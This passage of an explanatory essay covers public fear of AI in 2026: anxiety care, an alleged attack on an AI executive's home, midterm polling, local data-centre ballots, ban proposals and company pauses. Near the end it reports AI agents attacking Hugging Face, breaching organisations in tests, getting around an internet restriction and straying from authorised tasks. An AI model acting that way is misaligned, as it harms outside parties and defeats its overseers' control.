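The first question works well for someone whose employer has just announced that AI will replace half the department, but poorly for someone who fears extinction, because nobody knows how large that threat is. AI researchers' estimates differ so widely that a psychiatrist can't call a patient's estimate of 20 per cent a symptom. The other three questions don't depend on the true risk. Two people may both put the chance of disaster at 20 per cent, while one sleeps well and sees friends and the other has stopped leaving the house. Only the second person needs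 treatment, even if the estimate is correct.

A clinician who dismisses the fear may also fail to help. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, a post on an online forum, describes a hypothetical anxious woman called Bella who learns that nobody knows how to make a very capable AI safe. Her therapist treats the fear as irrational, which doesn't help. Reassurance won't work if she knows more about the subject than her therapist does.

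Jo suggests several treatments, including cognitive and behavioural therapy, learning how AI works, and restoring contact with other people. Jo also warns that although chatbots can bring patients temporary relief, some vulnerable people may use them in place of friends or treatment and become more isolated. Most of this advice comes from experience with other kinds of anxiety, and Jo calls for clinical studies of how well AI anxiety responds to treatment.

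### A resignation and an attack

A few people have made drastic decisions that they, or the authorities, link to a fear of AI. One of them, Jacob Coxon, resigned peacefully from Anthropic.

According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), a 20-year-old man threw a petrol bomb on 10 April 2026 at the San Francisco home of an AI company's chief executive, whom he had travelled from Texas to kill. News reports identify the executive as Sam Altman of OpenAI. The man then allegedly went to the company's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. PBS's *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home* reported that the bomb set a gate on fire but nobody was hurt.

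Prosecutors say the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors. His writings described AI as a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction", according to court filings cited in AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). In May, he pleaded not guilty to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson. He also faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm.

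His lawyer gives another explanation, that he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, and says he had publicly argued for peaceful measures against the dangers of AI. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported in July that he was receiving treatment and that a judge had set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Both explanations could be true, since a person in a psychotic crisis may build a delusion around a fear that others hold calmly.

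He had been active two years earlier in an online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* reported that PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute both condemned the violence, and that it was unclear what had prompted the attack. Tens of millions of Americans see a high risk that AI will cause human extinction, so that belief alone is almost useless for predicting who will become violent.

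## What has public fear changed in politics, law and business?

Public unease about AI has most clearly affected data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other internet services. In 2026 American voters restricted them in dozens of local ballots, and politicians in both parties turned against them. Opponents complained mostly about the environment, noise and electricity bills. The fear of losing control of AI has so far led to proposed laws and voluntary promises, while the main pauses by AI companies followed accidents.

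### Did AI decide the midterms?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, and two surveys give opposite impressions of how much AI had to do with it. In an NBC News exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). But in a survey by the Republican polling firm Cygnal, only 1 per cent said that AI drove their vote. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, gave that figure at a webinar (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

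Both figures can be right because the pollsters seem to have asked different questions. In the exit poll, people could rate several issues as crucial, while Cygnal appears to have asked for a single main reason. Other polls differ in the same way. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which people were asked for one issue, and Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) describes one with separate questions about 16 issues.

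| What voters had to say about AI or data centres | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The most important issue in their vote | New York Times/Siena, October | Under 1% |
| What drove their vote | Cygnal, after the election | 1% |
| A "crucial" factor | NBC exit poll | 23% |
| "Very important" to their vote | Pew Research Center, published October | 44% |
| A "crucial" or "major" factor | NBC exit poll | 56% |

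If 23 out of 100 voters call AI crucial, many of them probably also call government corruption or the cost of living crucial. *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* reports that more than half of actual voters called corruption crucial, and almost as many said the same of the cost of living (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026). If voters could name only one issue and 22 of those 23 chose something other than AI, its share would fall to 1 per cent. CBS News (2026) published answers both to questions that let voters rate several issues and to questions that made them pick one, and the economy came first when they had to pick one.

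The 23 per cent figure has less independent support than it seems to. CNN published the same figure, and Siewert reports in *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* that the Associated Press found about a quarter of voters called AI crucial. But SSRS (2025), a polling firm, says all the national networks and the Associated Press relied on its single voter poll in 2025. If they did so again, the matching figures come from one survey. Cygnal's number has a different weakness, because Buchanan quoted it in conversation without giving the full question.

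Neither figure measures how many votes AI changed. A lifelong Democrat can honestly call AI crucial and still vote as she would have anyway. But if AI led only 1 per cent of voters to switch from the Republican to the Democrat, the gap between them would change by two percentage points, enough to decide a close race.

*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults. Among those who opposed data centres in their community, 48 per cent planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives and 25 per cent for the Republican. Opposition to data centres was still linked to planning to vote Democratic after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. Either could have caused the other, because people who had already chosen a Democrat may have adopted that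 candidate's view of data centres.

Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026) reports that between May and October, the share planning to vote Democratic rose from 54 to 61 per cent among people living within about a mile of a data centre, and from 53 to 55 per cent nationwide. The difference is suggestive, but chance could account for much of it because so few people in a national sample live that close to a data centre.

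The state results suggest that voters who answered "crucial" or "major" were partly expressing a national mood. In Ohio, where data centres featured in the Senate race and on 21 local ballots, 55 per cent of voters chose one of those answers, compared with 53 per cent in Mississippi and 56 per cent nationally. If local campaigning had made the issue matter to voters, Ohio's share should have been clearly higher than the others.

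Prices better explain the election as a whole. About nine in ten voters told the Associated Press that the cost of living was a crucial or major factor, and about two-thirds said President Trump's policies had increased inflation. People also blame data centres for higher electricity bills, so a voter who was angry about a data centre may have been voting about prices rather than AI.

The effect on politicians is easier to document. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", then announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin describe this as a response to the backlash. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who called it a pause "in name only". Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, also became more sceptical of data centres before the election, which he won. PBS News'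 *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from the Republicans had all run on hard-line positions against data centres.

### Forty-one local ballots

Voters in ten states also decided directly on data centres in local ballots. The side that wanted limits won 40 of the 41 measures on 3 November, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia.

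| Outcome | Kind of measure | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Full ban | 5 |
| Approved | Partial ban, such as a ban on large data centres only | 12 |
| Approved | Six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved | Zoning rules | 2 |
| Approved | Public vote required before certain developments | 2 |
| Approved | Financial guarantees from developers | 1 |
| Approved | Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
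| Defeated | Rezoning or land-use change that would allow data centres | 5 |
| Defeated | Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 |
| Defeated | Non-binding statement of support | 7 |
| Defeated | Extra review of large developments | 1 |

The last row shows the industry's only win. Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a proposal to require public hearings before the city could approve large industrial projects.

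Some headlines made the results sound more drastic than they were. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) is wrong according to Ballotpedia's count, which shows full bans in only three states and no successful restriction in North Dakota. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) says that, outside Harwood, voters banned data centres or halted all planned facilities, but nine of the 41 measures were non-binding and others only changed the rules for approval.

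Counts of the measures differ too. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives 45 for 3 November, citing a tracker by the polling firm Redbud Consulting. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) gives at least 50, but that is Ballotpedia's figure for the whole year, which includes 41 measures on 3 November, six earlier ones and three scheduled for December.

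The difference between 41 and 45 is harder to explain. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes measures that ask directly about data centres, including bans, power limits, rezoning, agreements with developers and advisory questions. Ballotpedia's list also includes all of these. A third list, WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), adds votes to remove officials who had supported data centres. The industry lost nearly everywhere on all three lists.

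Still, the 40 out of 41 result doesn't fairly represent American opinion. Capital B reports that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, and citizens are most likely to collect signatures where a project has already made people angry. Ohio had 21 of the 41, and a statewide coalition helped more than a dozen communities there write theirs. Four of the 13 defeated pro-development measures concerned separate sites in Wilmington, Ohio. National polls also find majorities against local data centres, but smaller ones, from 57 per cent in a June poll by Reuters (2026) and Ipsos to 76 per cent in the NBC exit poll.

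### Electricity bills or superintelligence?

The approved measures regulate land, electricity, water and money. None of the measures Ballotpedia describes depends on what an AI system can do. The most common limit, especially in the Midwest, is a cap on a site's power demand, typically 25 megawatts, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. A small data centre could run a dangerous model without breaking either rule.

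People's own explanations are mostly local as well. The Conversation's survey asked respondents why they opposed data centres and let them answer in their own words:

- 28 per cent mentioned harm to the environment, such as the use of water;
- 15 per cent mentioned their quality of life, including noise;
- 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the AI industry;
- 10 per cent mentioned higher utility bills.

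Fear of superintelligence could account for only part of the 13 per cent, which also includes people who distrust the companies. One person in this group wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which could refer to many kinds of danger. As with the exit polls, the answers depend on how the question is asked. When Reuters and Ipsos asked directly, 77 per cent worried that AI would make electricity more expensive, far more than the 10 per cent who mentioned bills unprompted as a reason to oppose data centres.

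Worries about jobs are harder to separate from local complaints. In focus groups, Buchanan heard people describe data centres as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". They were partly complaining that a town gives up land and water and gets few jobs in return. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stand for a fear of "being replaced by AI". People can vote on a local data centre, which gives them a say they don't have over whether a company automates their work.

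Attitudes to AI do seem to affect how people view data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who thought AI would help society were more open to a data centre in their community than those who thought it would do more harm than good. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argues that wider anxieties about AI influence how people see the buildings, though he doesn't consider the local objections irrational. But these anxieties can't easily explain why opposition grew so fast in the first half of 2026, since the Annenberg panel's views of AI's effect on the country barely changed in that time.

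### Campaigners, money and cancelled projects

The largest protest movement about AI in the United States opposes data centres, so it is only partly about AI. Mother Jones cites a tracking website that lists 268 local groups in 37 states, with more than 300,000 people involved. Capital B traces the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups fought pollution from a facility run by Elon Musk's company xAI. Conserve Ohio is now collecting signatures for an amendment to the state constitution that would ban large data centres. Some members of the movement would be satisfied if a data centre moved to the next county, whereas campaigners against superintelligence, such as PauseAI, want to halt AI development everywhere.

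The protests have probably cost the industry a lot of money. According to Mother Jones, the climate news site Heatmap counted more than $260 billion of planned data centres cancelled in 2026 before the election. Developers can build elsewhere, so AI spending may not have fallen by that much, and some projects may have failed for lack of power or finance rather than because of protests.

The new restrictions will mostly affect future projects. WVXU expects Ohio projects that already have permits or are under construction to go ahead largely as planned, and the National Law Review notes that state law often protects existing approvals. The votes may slow the industry's growth, but owners of existing data centres, including some of the companies that voters were angry with, could benefit because less new competition may let them charge higher rents.

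AI companies and investors spent heavily on the elections. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in support when it launched in August 2025. Its groups supported candidates from both parties. Capital B reports that Musk spent $474 million, but most of this can't be counted as AI lobbying because it went to Republicans and conservative groups as well as candidates who favoured AI. Capital B also cites an estimate from Data Center Resistance, which opposes the industry, that tech companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

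*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that pro-AI political groups struggled to turn their spending into victories. They may still influence the new Congress, because a network that funds both parties probably supported some of the winners.

### Should governments ban superintelligence?

The fear of extinction is expressed more directly in Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar are behind two bills, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, to pause AI development. Common Dreams reported that 68 per cent of voters backed the proposal, but support for a pause depends heavily on the alternatives a pollster offers.

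Bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its two-year term ends, and the current term ends in early January 2027. If these lapse, their sponsors can reintroduce them in a Congress with Democratic majorities. President Trump could veto them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The Cato Institute expects broad AI regulation to meet resistance from a White House that prefers companies to regulate themselves.

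The case for a ban on superintelligence is strongest if nobody could correct a mistake. A government can recall a faulty car after the first accidents, but it might not get a second chance with a system that nobody can stop. A law would also solve a problem that companies cannot solve individually, since a company that stops alone loses customers to its rivals without making the world much safer. The incidents of 2026 strengthen this case a little because they showed that leading companies can lose track of much weaker systems.

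A practical objection is that lawmakers have to define what they are banning before anyone has built it. A rule against systems that "far exceed" humans would be hard to enforce because a developer may not know what a model can do until training is over. The computing power used in training is easier to measure in advance, but Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms triple what the same hardware can achieve each year. After two years, a fixed limit would therefore allow models with nine times the effective computing power. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit or test models during training.

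Opponents also argue that a national ban would move the work abroad. The Cato Institute makes this argument against the ban on data centres that Sanders has called for since the local votes. It cites a $15 billion expansion that Google has announced in Malaysia, and warns that smaller American firms could run short of computing capacity. It prefers to let local communities decide, even when they reject a project. Cato's argument is a good one against treating 41 local votes as a national mandate, but it is weaker against a ban on superintelligence, because an escaped system in Malaysia would be as dangerous to Ohio as one in Texas. Preventing that would require an international agreement, which is much harder to get than an American law.

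If superintelligence could be made safe, a ban would also delay any medical or scientific advances it might bring, and some people would die waiting for them. Whether the ban is still justified depends largely on how likely disaster is, and even AI researchers disagree enormously about that.

### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

A law against superintelligence would also need to avoid confusion with the government's use of the term. On 29 September 2026 the White House (2026) published Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage. Congress could therefore debate a ban on "superintelligence" while federal agencies use nearly the same word for ordinary office software. A clear statutory definition would prevent legal confusion, but people who only read the headlines might still think Congress wanted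 to ban all AI, or that the government already had superintelligence.

The new name spread quickly within the government. In early October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Other institutions have been slower to adopt the name. Shortly before the order, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, but a Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune.

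Voters' views do not seem to have improved since the name change. In the Associated Press survey, about six in ten said AI would hurt society more than help it, a share similar to those in polls before the order. This comparison doesn't test the new term, since news reports of the election polls still refer to "AI". Pollsters could test it by asking a random half of their sample about "AI" and the other half about "Super Intelligence". The earlier experiment with the name "killer robots" suggests the effect may well be small.

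On the day of the order, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. An auditor could still help by finding problems that a company has missed or would prefer to keep quiet, but a company that ignores the auditor or leaves the accord risks only its reputation.

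Public fear may have encouraged the signatories, who met five weeks before the midterms. The accord also came days after OpenAI paused work on its most capable models and less than three weeks after Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators and a slower pace. With so many possible causes in the same month, the timing can't show which mattered most.

### Why AI companies paused

The companies' own pauses have clearer causes, because each of the main ones followed a particular failure. After OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. After Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests, the company halted its external hacking evaluations and suspended some riskier training for several weeks.

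OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent got around a restriction on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that this pause covered all other training, testing and use of the company's most capable models that involved tools. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

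These dates match the incidents much better than public opinion. The pauses began within weeks of the failures, while national polls barely moved between August and September. Public fear may have made the companies more careful by making another accident more damaging to them, but it didn't determine when they paused.

Competition has pushed companies in the other direction. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, according to Semafor, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. In the same month, most Americans told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly. Anthropic evidently gave more weight to what its rivals might do. A company could argue that pausing would only hand the lead to someone less careful, but every company in the race can make the same argument.

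### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom was among the most pessimistic about AI of the 15 countries Public First surveyed, but the government has not responded with a broad law. An official AI policy update on 7 September 2026 listed no bill on the most advanced systems. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

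China has gone further in regulating human-like AI, although Dong and colleagues found that fear of AI there was among the lowest in the 20 countries they surveyed. Rules for services that imitate human interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to switch off customised human-like agents before the deadline. Dong and colleagues asked about AI in jobs such as judge and doctor, so Chinese people may be more worried about artificial companions than those results suggest. But a government that doesn't depend on competitive elections can also restrict a technology for its own reasons, even if the public doesn't fear it.
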